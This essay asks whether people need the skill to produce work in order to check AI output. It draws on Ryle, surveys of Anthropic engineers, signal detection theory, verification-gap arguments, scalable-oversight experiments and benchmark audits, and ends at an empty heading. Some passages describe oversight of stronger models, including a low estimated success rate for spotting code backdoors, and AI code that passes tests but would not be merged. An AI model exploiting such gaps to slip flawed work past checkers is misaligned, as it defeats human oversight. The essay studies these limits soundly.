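# Does checking AI output require the skill to produce it?

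## The argument that only those who can do the work can check it

AI systems now produce code, translations, diagnoses and legal drafts, which people then check. One long-standing view is that only people who can do such work can check it. If so, an organisation that hands production to machines will in time lose the people who could tell whether the output is right. Software engineers are debating this a great deal because many of them have already stopped writing code.

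Jarett Malouf has coded for over a decade, works at a large technology company, and describes in The New Atlantis' *Stack Underflow* (2026) handing much of the job to an AI agent. Partly for fun, Malouf took a coding test. The problem was simple, and Malouf could have taught someone else the solution but could not write it, because building a tree (a standard branching data structure) in Java had become too hard. By Malouf's account, the codebase of such a company runs to billions of lines, and one failed deployment can cost millions of dollars. If Malouf had to approve a change the agent proposed to the company's software, Malouf would understand what the change was for and how the design should work, but it is unclear whether that would be enough to notice an error in the code.

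The volume of AI output makes the question harder. Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, who had shipped 27 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) on one day and 22 the next, all written by the company's model, Claude. Someone who spent eight hours only on checking would have about 18 minutes for each of the 27.

### Checking, and what "being able to do the work" means

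Checking means deciding whether finished work is correct and fit for use. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) uses the term "supervisory engineering work" for tasks that include judging whether to accept AI-suggested code, scanning it for errors and making sure it fits the rest of the program. Engineers do not always think of these tasks as testing or code review, so they may be doing more checking than they report.

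Checking can be split into detection (noticing that something is wrong), location (finding where) and repair (fixing it). If a payroll program overpays everyone who joins mid-month, an accountant who has never programmed can detect the fault from the monthly totals. Finding the line that miscounts the days requires someone who can read code, and correcting it without breaking the rule for people who leave mid-month requires someone who can write code. Repair is small-scale production, so it almost trivially requires the skill to produce. The dispute is about whether detection and location require it too.

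"Production skill", the ability to make a given kind of work without AI, is also ambiguous. People who say that a checker should "know how to write code" may mean that the checker should have written the code being checked, be able to write similar code today, or have been able to in the past.

People find more errors in work they produced themselves. Participants in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) found 88.5% of planted errors in code they had written, 80% in code they had made with an AI model and 66.9% in code they had never seen. But much of that advantage came from remembering the code, and a colleague reviewing someone else's program never had it. So the argument has to rest on the checker's ability to do the work, either now or in the past. If past ability is enough, Malouf can go on checking until retirement and the trouble starts with Malouf's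 successors, but if a checker needs present ability, it may have started already.

### How strong is the claim?

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the strong version of this argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he wrote that a competent critic of prose, experiments or embroidery "must at least know how to write, experiment or sew". He reasoned that skilled performers are already critics, because they watch for mistakes as they work. Skilled spectators watch for the same mistakes and apply the same criteria, so doing and judging use the same knowledge. Someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch uses that knowledge to tie it, to spot another person's clumsy attempt, and to trace a bad knot back to the slip that caused it (location, in the terms above).

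Ryle then softens this a good deal. He says judging takes less competence than doing, so a good drama critic may be an indifferent actor or playwright. Nor does a good judge have to put the criticism into words, since a well-trained sailor boy can see that a knot is wrong without being able to describe how to tie it. Ryle still requires *some* mastery, but the threshold is low, and people who worry about losing skills should note that a skill can fade quite far before it drops below it. In Ryle's cases, the critic also follows how the work is done, whereas a diner who finds the soup too salty is judging the result and needs no view about the cooking.

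People often confuse Ryle's claim with two weaker ones. The first is that production skill helps a checker but isn't necessary. The second is that most checkers happen to have learned by producing. If production skill is necessary, every checker has to keep producing. If it only helps, an employer can weigh the errors it would help catch against the cost of the practice. If producing is only the usual way to learn, someone could design another way.

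### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Some errors get past every test and every look at the results, and only someone who judges the work itself will catch them.
2. People form that judgement by producing such work.
3. The judgement fades when they stop producing.
4. New checkers can gain it only through the same production work.

Therefore whoever hands over production loses, in time, the ability to check.

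Premises 1 to 3 concern people who can already check AI output. If only those premises held, an organisation could still train replacements some other way, but premise 4 rules this out. If premise 3 is false but the others hold, the organisation still loses its ability to check as those people retire.

Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2, although writers often assume it does. Most people learned to read by sounding out words but do not have to keep doing so to stay literate. Engineers who have stopped writing code usually still work with it by reviewing it, and that practice may be enough to maintain their judgement.

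In the blog post *If you stop writing code, you also get worse at reviewing it*, the developer Christian Ekrem (2026) moves from losing the skill to produce work to losing the skill to check it. He imagines the jazz guitarist John Scofield giving up playing, instructing other guitarists instead, and claiming that his musicianship was still improving. The claim would be absurd as far as Scofield's playing goes, but that doesn't settle whether he would become worse at hearing a wrong note, which is the kind of decline the post's title asserts. Ekrem's other example, an author who only reads and comments on other people's prose, has the same gap, because the decline he predicts is in the author's writing.

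Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", building on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" from 1983. Part of their evidence concerns lost skill. Much of the rest concerns failures that can also affect a fully skilled engineer, such as fatigue from approving one request after another, or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. Rest may cure the fatigue, whereas a lost skill needs retraining, so careless approval is weak evidence for premise 3.

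Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections:

- *People will adapt, as they did to search engines.* This amounts to doubting that the decline lasts. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, in plans with many steps.
- *Better tools and explanations will solve the problem.* This bears on premise 1, since a good enough tool might leave nothing that only expert judgement could catch. Their reply is that explanations can themselves be wrong, and that weighing them draws on the same capacities that are in decline.
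- *Well-aligned AI will need no vigilant overseer.* This leaves the four premises alone and denies that the conclusion matters. They answer that nobody has demonstrated the advances it assumes, and that regulations require human oversight now.

The reply about tools seems the strongest of these, but it applies only to tools that produce explanations. If a test fails when the program is wrong, the person running it does not have to judge an explanation.

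Some people who worry about junior staff argue for the fourth premise in particular. In *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, a talk to software engineers at the QCon London conference, Allan (2026) described a "supervision paradox" in which AI tools disrupt how juniors build skill, but the industry will later need those juniors to oversee the tools.

### The engineers at Anthropic

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, which calls it the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that may wither from using it too much. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average they reported using Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more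 than a fifth of their work, so most of what Claude did for them still needed some supervision. One employee worried less about losing the skills themselves than about no longer being able to use AI safely.

Several interviews bear on particular premises. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a gifted junior, and that only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem (premise 1). A senior engineer mostly used Claude where they already knew what the answer should look like, and credited that knowledge to years of doing the work the hard way (premise 2). Another described how premise 4 might operate. An engineer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of code and documentation irrelevant to the bug, and comes to understand the whole system by doing so. When Claude goes straight to the bug,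 the engineer doesn't gain that understanding.

Other engineers disagreed, for different reasons:

- One did not worry much about erosion, because Claude still made them think problems through and had sped up their learning in some areas. That is a denial of premise 3, at least for this person.
- One admitted to "atrophying" as a software engineer, but said the skills could come back if needed and were not needed now. The trouble with relying on this is that someone has to notice the need, and noticing is part of what may have faded.
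- One had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write the critical code well.
- One rejected the talk of getting rusty because it assumes that coding will someday return to what it was. The argument doesn't need that assumption, though. It needs only that people go on checking.

Some staff also compared the change to earlier ones, when programmers stopped managing memory by hand and let higher-level languages do it. An engineer who made a similar comparison added that most programmers had lost their deep understanding of memory in the process. How far the comparison holds depends on premise 1. Programmers could safely forget memory management to the extent that the languages handled it reliably, and an AI agent would have to be about as reliable before they could forget code in the same way.

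The study is weak evidence. Its findings about skill are all self-reported, and nobody tested whether any of these people had become worse at finding errors. Self-reports in this area have been wrong before. For example, Anthropic cites work by METR, an AI research nonprofit, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up. The respondents worked for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and did not answer anonymously. Both facts would push them towards praising Claude, which gives their worries a little more weight. But 68 of the 132 had answered open invitations on internal channels, and the interviewees were the first 53 to respond, so people with strong views are probably overrepresented. The report also gives no count of how many shared the worry about supervision.

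The study is also dated. The strongest models its subjects could use were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic has since superseded. In the six months before the survey, the longest run of actions that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, took without human input had grown on average from 9.8 to 21.2. Engineers who delegate more than the study's subjects did may have lost more practice, or may need it less.

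### What would refute each premise

Premise 1 fails for any work in which tests, proofs or measured results catch every error that matters. A researcher could collect errors that experts found by reading, then run these checks on the same items to see whether they miss any of those errors. The answer will differ between fields, and between kinds of error within a field.

People who have never been able to produce the work, but who check it as well as those who have, would be strong evidence against premise 2. One clear group of them would refute Ryle's version, but not the weaker claim that production skill helps. To refute that claim, a researcher would have to compare producers and non-producers with similar knowledge of the subject and find no difference in how well they check.

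Testing premise 3 requires following, for years, experienced people who have stopped producing work but still check it. They have to be tested at intervals without their usual tools, because a test with the AI switched on measures the person and the AI together. If these people's unaided checking holds steady over those years, the premise is wrong.

Premise 4 could be tested with a training course in which novices practise finding errors, with prompt feedback, and never produce the work themselves. If they end up checking as well as colleagues who learned by producing, then producing the work is the usual way to learn to check it, but not the only way. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, which models how much checking ability an organisation should keep, Gan and Gan (2026) allow that simulations or designed exercises may replace routine production if they turn out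 to teach the same thing.

### Measuring how well someone checks

All of these tests need a measure of checking, and the share of errors caught is a bad one. If a checker reviews 100 faulty items and 100 sound ones, the *hit rate* is the share of faulty items the checker flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items the checker flags by mistake. Someone who rejects all 200 items has a hit rate of 100% but has shown no skill, because the false-alarm rate is also 100%.

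Signal detection theory, which psychologists use in experiments on perception, separates the two things that are mixed up here. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* sets out, an observer receives noisy evidence and says "yes" when it passes some threshold, or criterion. The observer can move the criterion at will, and does so when the payoffs change. An engineer who expects blame for the next outage will flag more changes, good and bad alike. Sensitivity, written d′, is the part that stays put when only the criterion moves:

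d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the checker cannot tell faulty work from sound work.

| Checker | Faulty items flagged (of 100) | Sound items flagged (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80 | 20 | 1.68 |
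| Cautious about flagging | 50 | 5 | 1.64 |
| Suspicious | 95 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Rejects everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The suspicious checker catches the most faults of the first three and is much the worst at telling faulty work from sound. The balanced and the cautious checkers are almost equally able, although one catches 30 more faults than the other. (For the last row z(100%) is infinite, so the formula needs a correction. The one in *Rhythmic Modulation of Visual Perception by Continuous Rhythmic Auditory Stimulation* adds 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total. Both rates become 100.5/101, and the difference is 0.)

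In Gan and Gan's model, when the automated checker fails, an organisation whose skills have declined catches 21.5% of errors if it tolerates false alarms on 5% of sound items, and 50.6% if it tolerates them on 20%. The hit rate alone would be badly misleading here, because the organisation's ability to tell errors from sound items is the same in both cases (d′ is about 0.86).

False alarms also create more work in practice than a test with equal numbers of faulty and sound items suggests. If 20 of 1,000 AI-written changes are faulty, the balanced checker flags 16 of those and 196 sound ones, and somebody has to investigate all 212. Because d′ measures only detection, a checker that flags a faulty item for the wrong reason still scores a hit. An experimenter who also wants to know whether checkers can locate faults has to ask them where the fault is.

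## When checking an answer is easier than finding it

Computer science has a precise version of the idea that checking takes less than producing. Take the numbers 3, 34, 4, 12, 5 and 2, and find some that add up to 9. Each number is either in the selection or out of it, which gives 2⁶ = 64 selections (counting the empty one), and someone with no better method may have to try most of them. But if a friend proposes 4 and 5, one addition confirms it. (2, 3 and 4 would do as well.)

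This difference, often called the generator–verifier gap, widens fast as the list grows. Every extra number doubles the possible selections, so a list of 60 has about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A computer that tried a billion a second would need more than 36 years to try them all, while checking one proposed selection still takes at most 59 additions. There are faster methods than trying every selection, but no known method stays fast on every long list of large numbers.

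Problems like this belong to a class called NP. A yes-or-no question ("do any of these numbers add up to 9?") is in NP if every "yes" has a piece of evidence, here the selection of numbers, that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without such evidence. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*), but nobody has published a proof. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Researchers have regarded that result as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

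Even a proof that P ≠ NP would settle little about everyday work. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, software could still handle the cases people care about well. The theory describes how difficulty grows as inputs get longer, not how hard it is for a lawyer to check one contract.

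The definition of NP also covers only the "yes" answers. If the target is 13 instead of 9, no selection works, but a checker can't confirm that by looking at any one selection. In this case a short argument proves it. The 34 is too big. With the 12 in, the rest would have to come to 1, and the smallest number is 2. With the 12 out, the other four come to 14, so reaching 13 would mean leaving out numbers that total 1, which is also impossible. The argument is easy to follow once somebody has thought of it, but for a long list there may not be a short one. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, notes that it is typically easier to prove that a solution exists than that none does, though some problems allow a "certificate of infeasibility", which is evidence that there is no solution.

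People who check AI output face both kinds of question. "Line 40 crashes when the list is empty" is like the claim about 9, because one run settles it, while "This program has no serious bugs" is like the claim about 13.

### Less time and less skill

Confirming that 4 and 5 add up to 9 takes less time and skill than finding them in a list of numbers. A child who can add can do the check, but finding the right numbers in a long list takes someone who can design a search. Complexity theory measures only the number of steps, though, while the argument about losing production skills depends on what the checker has to know, and a check with few steps can still require a lot of knowledge.

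In autumn 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, do not exist. The Oxford mathematician Ben Green shortened the proof from eight pages to five. Mathematicians had looked for such a proof for decades, but any expert can check those five pages in a few hours, according to *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The checker still has to be an expert, though, and even a layperson with a month to check the proof would first have to learn the field.

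But checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, as the AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Much of that checking is looking things up, which people can do even if they couldn't have written the essay.

With unlimited time, someone who can recognise the right answer can also produce it by trying every candidate on a finite list. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved a formal counterpart for statements about computer programs. When the range of possible statements is finite, finding sound ones and checking a given one are equivalent problems, ignoring how long they take. A person who can tell good code from bad but can't write any would never get a program this way by hand, because there are far too many candidates, but the method becomes practical when an AI model proposes plausible ones.

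### The program that halts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that people are wrong to conclude from complexity theory that checking is generally easier than finding. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the theory supports that conclusion only for those problems.

His counterexample is a request for a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops. Anyone who has had one programming lesson can write one, since a single line that prints a word will do. But no procedure can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program halts. If one existed, someone could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of the answer. The program would loop for ever if the answer was "halts" and stop if the answer was "runs for ever",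 so either answer would be wrong.

One commenter replied that a checker doesn't have to decide whether every program halts. Suppose a customer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches. The customer could buy a precision instrument to measure it, or ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a halting program and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic can ask the author for a different one. Another commenter added that a program with no loops or recursive calls obviously halts, so the trivial solutions to Wentworth's problem are also trivial to check.

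This seems right, but a checker who sends back everything unclear will also send back a lot of sound work, which is a high false-alarm rate in the terms of the previous section. Rewriting that work took a colleague days, but an AI model can usually do it in minutes. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, complains that most of the mathematics papers in OpenAI's mass release that October were hard to read, even for experts. Fortnow then asked Claude for a better-written version of one of the proofs, and got it.

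Producers can also make checking easier by handing over more than the result. A commenter gave the example of a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Making one takes a single multiplication, but a checker who sees only the product may have to factor it, which is very hard for large numbers. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the check is easy. Others suggested that whoever writes a program should supply a proof that it halts, and that the checker should return any proof that is too hard to follow. Websites do something similar when they refuse raw HTML from users, because it is hard to confirm that it is harmless, and accept a simpler format instead.

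Wentworth's main answer to the sand-pile reply was that the producer may be an adversary who looks for work that seems clear but isn't. He also doubted the everyday examples, arguing that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, he argued, almost nobody would feel competent to review. A commenter replied that under such a law nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a reasonable chance of catching problems.

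That commenter also thought that AI could do much of the noticing. Finding a security hole in a large program is very hard, but confirming a correct report of one is usually easy. In a contest for "underhanded" C code, entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking programs, and the commenter found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone pointed them out. Wentworth objected that people would mostly fail to notice cases that were too hard for them, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. The reply was that in software someone can settle the matter by attacking the program.

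Another reader raised a different objection, that fixing the flaws an AI reports never lets anyone know that no flaws remain. This is the claim about 13 again, and nobody in the thread really answered it. For premise 1, the exchange suggests that people without the skill to produce the work may be able to confirm many of the errors a tool finds, but that the errors it misses are still a problem.

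### Defects that buyers do not look for

Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which tries to trace most of his disagreements with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to one difference. He thinks Christiano believes that verifying solutions is generally easy in some sense, and that people can therefore safely delegate work, including AI safety research. Wentworth disagrees, and gives the example of things in his house, including a keyboard, a desk, a water bottle and a refrigerator. He expects that if he researched any of them in depth, he would usually find unnecessary flaws that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't know what to look for when he bought it, and since other buyers don't either, the manufacturer has little reason to improve it.

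Wentworth's clearest example is a sore neck. A person adjusts to a badly positioned chair and screen without noticing, and the pain comes hours later, with no obvious cause. Similarly, he expects people to get bad alignment research from AI because they don't fully understand what they want or which features of the work matter.

Some replies defended the ordinary buyer. One commenter said they could tell that a water bottle was watertight, that a pepper grinder ground pepper and that a chair was comfortable, without knowing how to make any of them. Another, who shares much of Christiano's outlook, objected that the claim was only ever that checking is *easier*, so a flaw that buyers miss counts against the claim only if they would have found it easier to make a better chair from scratch. Several people also said Christiano had been misrepresented. According to one, he thinks hiring is hard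 because it is hard to verify that someone is good at a job.

Checking can indeed be far easier than producing, but checkers can still miss errors that matter. An organisation that has handed over production needs to know how many of those errors its checkers will miss. Wentworth adds that buyers can easily outsource whatever they can easily check, so the properties that are hard to check become the bottleneck.

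His household examples give less support to the view that checking something requires the skill to make it. A carpentry course probably wouldn't have prevented anyone's neck pain. People needed to know that screen height matters, and a physiotherapist would know that without ever having built a desk. Knowing what to look for is a kind of expertise, and making things is only one way to gain it.

Part of the dispute also comes from ambiguity in the word "problem". Wentworth claims that most real problems lie outside NP, such as choosing the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values. A commenter replied that this isn't a computational problem. No amount of computing power would help, because nobody can write a specification, a statement of what counts as a right answer. Wentworth has the same trouble with code from a contractor, since in his experience stating exactly what he wants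 in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the program.

The answer also depends on the size of the piece under review. One programmer in the thread gets lost when a colleague takes over halfway through a task, but can review and approve the colleague's finished change much faster than writing it would have taken. Judging whether the feature was worth building is harder still, and the answer may become clear only after users have had it for months. An engineer who approves AI-written changes all day could be reviewing each change well while nobody asks whether the features are worth building.

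### What makes a check cheap

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify:

- *Objective truth.* Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- *Speed.* Checking a solution takes seconds.
- *Scale.* Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- *Low noise.* The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- *Continuous reward.* It is easy to rank solutions from better to worse, instead of only passing or failing them.

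Wei drew up the list to predict what AI will learn to do. His "verifier's law" holds that how easily people can train AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The properties therefore suit automatic checks better than human ones. A person judging a single piece of work doesn't need to check many answers at once or rank them. Low noise and agreement on what counts as a good answer matter for both kinds of check. Checking can also take much longer than proposing an answer. In Wei's example, it takes a second to propose that people eat only bison and broccoli, but years to find out whether the diet is good for them.

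Work done in advance can also make checking easier. Marking a competition problem is tedious without the answer key and trivial with it, and a good set of tests likewise makes a program easier to check. Someone with the skill still has to prepare the key or the tests, but one expert may do this for thousands of later checkers.

A layperson can see that photographs load on a website like Instagram, but that is a very unreliable way to tell whether the site leaks passwords. Wei therefore overstates how easy checking is when he writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether such a site is working properly, even though a team of engineers took years to build it.

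In *LLM verification*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) argues that a property is easy to check when human judgement is the ground truth. If people find a joke funny, for example, it is funny. Checking is harder when the answer depends on facts about the world. Cunningham's examples of easy checks include whether an image looks good, whether a sudoku solution is valid and whether code passes a specific test. His harder ones include whether code fulfils its specification and whether an academic paper is of high quality.

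According to Cunningham, a patient can judge whether a doctor's letter is readable without being able to write one, while whether the diagnosis is right depends on the patient's body. But this distinction doesn't perfectly match how hard the checking is, because some judgements are up to a small group of experts who may disagree.

If Wei's law is roughly right, AI should improve fastest at work that machines can check easily, so human checkers will increasingly spend their time on the rest. Sudoku, where answers are easy to check, would then be a poor guide to how hard their job will be.

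### Judging with AI help

AI may be able to help people with the rest. In *Automated alignment researchers*, Anthropic uses the term "scalable oversight" for research on aligning models smarter than humans, and says that people have discussed it mostly in theory. But some experiments have given a weaker judge help from AI. In an early one, *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that critiques written by a model helped people spot flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed.

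In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a text that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. Weaker models acting as judges chose it 76% of the time, compared with 48% without the debate.

These judges lacked information, though, not skill, since they could have answered the questions by reading the text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate again beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge had not seen the text. The results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model. An employee who can't read code is more like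 the weaker model than the person without the text, so the higher figures are a poor guide to how much debate would help the employee.

Later work has tried to measure how this changes as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of different strengths play games in which one side oversees the other. They estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess means the stronger player takes about ten points in every eleven games. The estimates differed greatly between tasks, with 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for a game about spotting a backdoor in code. Both sides were models, so these numbers may not carry over to people. AI help can also lower a judge's accuracy when it makes a persuasive case for a wrong answer.

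### Choosing between research proposals

In some fields, even people experienced at producing the work find it hard to judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers which of two research proposals they preferred, then tested whether AI models chose the same one. They had the researchers discuss disagreements before revising their scores, and kept only the 92 pairs for which the researchers reported strong confidence in their labels. Even so, they put human agreement at only 77%, compared with 50% by chance.

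The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this score is barely distinguishable from guessing. One reader of the *TASTE* summary on LessWrong objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. More time might well raise both figures.

All the human judges did research of this kind themselves, so production skill evidently doesn't guarantee agreement. The study had no comparison group of non-producers, so it doesn't show how much the skill helped. Agreement also doesn't show that the judges were right, because nobody carried out both proposals in each pair to see which turned out better. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limit with a much larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, because its labels come from the soundness scores that conference reviewers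 gave. Both answer keys consist of expert opinion about questions that could only be settled by carrying out the research.

Non-experts in such fields often judge work by its polish. A carefully written proposal used to be some evidence of a careful researcher, but Cunningham expects this to stop working as AI makes good presentation easy to produce. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has evidence that presentation is already a poor guide to quality. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals from literature that ended in 2025, and experts compared some of them with papers that human researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, so a judge who relied on the writing would have missed most of the difference.

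## Checking by tests, proofs and results

The strongest case against premise 1 comes from outcome checks, which examine what a piece of work does or leads to, regardless of how it was made. Tests, machine-checked proofs and measured results are all outcome checks. In a field where these checks catch every error that matters, the people in charge don't need the skill to produce the work.

Some programmers already work as if software were such a field. In "vibe coding", a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025, a developer tells an AI model what a program should do and judges the code by running it instead of reading it. *Vibe Coding*, a review of the evidence by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), describes one developer who ran about a hundred agents at once on a single codebase and did not stop to read the code. The review also documents security failures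 in deployed applications, which a developer who only runs the program may never notice.

### Four steps and a median

Checking by test has four steps. Someone writes a specification, turns it into tests, runs them and interprets any failures.

Suppose an AI model has written a function to find the median of a list, the middle value once the list is sorted. The function sorts the list and returns the item at position n//2, where n is the number of items, // divides and drops any remainder, and positions count from 0. For [3, 1, 2], n//2 is 1, so the function correctly returns 2, the item at position 1 of the sorted list. But a list with an even number of items has two middle values, and its median is halfway between them.

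| List | Sorted | The function returns | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| [4, 1, 3, 2] | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| [5, 5] | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| [] | (empty) | an error | none |

Running these tests takes no skill, and a non-programmer who knows what a median is can see that an output of 3 is wrong when the median is 2.5. But someone had to think of trying a list with an even number of items. The two middle values also have to differ, because a list like [5, 5] passes even though the code is wrong.

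A statistician who has never written code could think to test an even-length list, because they know that the median treats even-length lists as a special case. A programmer might get there by noticing that n//2 always gives a single position, never a point between two. A programmer is more likely to think of testing the empty list, because programs often receive empty lists, while few statisticians would ask for the median of nothing.

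A failed test also needs interpreting, because it shows only that the code and the test conflict. If the numbers are the floors on which four people work, and the user wants to know where to put the printer, 2.5 is useless and 3 is a sensible answer. The test is therefore wrong, but only someone who knows what the function is for can tell.

A checker can sometimes find a fault without knowing the right answer. For example, negating every number in a list should also negate the median. If a median function returns 3 for [4, 1, 3, 2] and −2 for [−4, −1, −3, −2], at least one of those answers is wrong. A computer could run this check on a million random lists without anyone working out a median, though someone still has to know the rule.

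An AI model can write the tests too, but then the code and the tests may share a mistake. If a model calculates the median of [4, 1, 3, 2] as 3 instead of 2.5, it will write a test that requires 3, and the function will pass. *Verifying AI-Written Code with Independent Checks* (2026) gives a small demonstration with two programs that read the tags at the top of a document. Both were deliberately written with the same bug, which runs two tags together. Their outputs agree, so the error shows up only when they are compared with an expected result that the programmer wrote down beforehand.

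### Tests as judges of AI code

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was a standard measure of how well AI models write code. Each problem comes from a fault reported in an open-source project, and its tests come from the change that fixed it. A model gets the report and the old code, writes its own fix, and succeeds only if the fix passes every test.

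OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, which it had put together, in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests rejected correct solutions that differed in some detail from the original fix. For example, one problem asks for a diagram tool to show type information, but its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution without a function of that name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered things the description didn't ask for, such as two other bugs that the original fix had also dealt with.

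OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed, so the share of flawed problems across the whole set is probably lower. But the 82 flawed problems would be 16% of the 500 even if the 362 problems it didn't audit had no flaws. Three expert engineers had independently reviewed every problem before it went into the set, so skilled programmers had missed these flaws.

The tests were unreliable partly because, as OpenAI pointed out in a further audit, developers write such tests to confirm one particular change, not to define what any acceptable solution must do. A pass can also mislead. The tests for another problem require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes while working on the problem.

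METR (2026) studied the opposite mistake, bad code that passes the tests. Four developers who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder. They would have refused to accept roughly half of the changes that passed the tests into their projects, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Their reasons, as daily.dev summarises them, included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to do the main job. Better tests might have caught the damage and the failures. Poor code quality is harder to test for, because badly organised code can still work correctly.

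The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and METR notes that, unlike human developers, they had no chance to revise their work after feedback. So the figure may be much too high for current agents working with a reviewer.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, grades code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours per task. Tests check whether the code behaves correctly, and an AI model judges qualities such as readability against the maintainers' criteria. To check the grading, each maintainer tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution, then wrote a valid but unusual one to see whether it would fail.

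One task is to add a function called LOG_WARNING that prints all of a program's warnings to its error output. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go to the file. Opus's solution therefore fails the criteria.

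Although the program does nothing wrong today, a tester could catch this error by redirecting LOG_WARNING to a file and checking whether whole warnings arrive there. But the tester would first have to foresee that sort of change, which maintainers learn to do by looking after software for years.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, puts more weight on unstated requirements that a good engineer would infer. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and a sibling part has the same bug, the model should fix both. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. A solution that fails any essential criterion gets zero and the rest get a weighted mark, so these scores are not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge.

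Maintainers also miss subtle problems. Cognition's audits often found them in code that the projects had already merged, and in one case an AI agent found a security hole in merged code.

### A proof that nobody has to read

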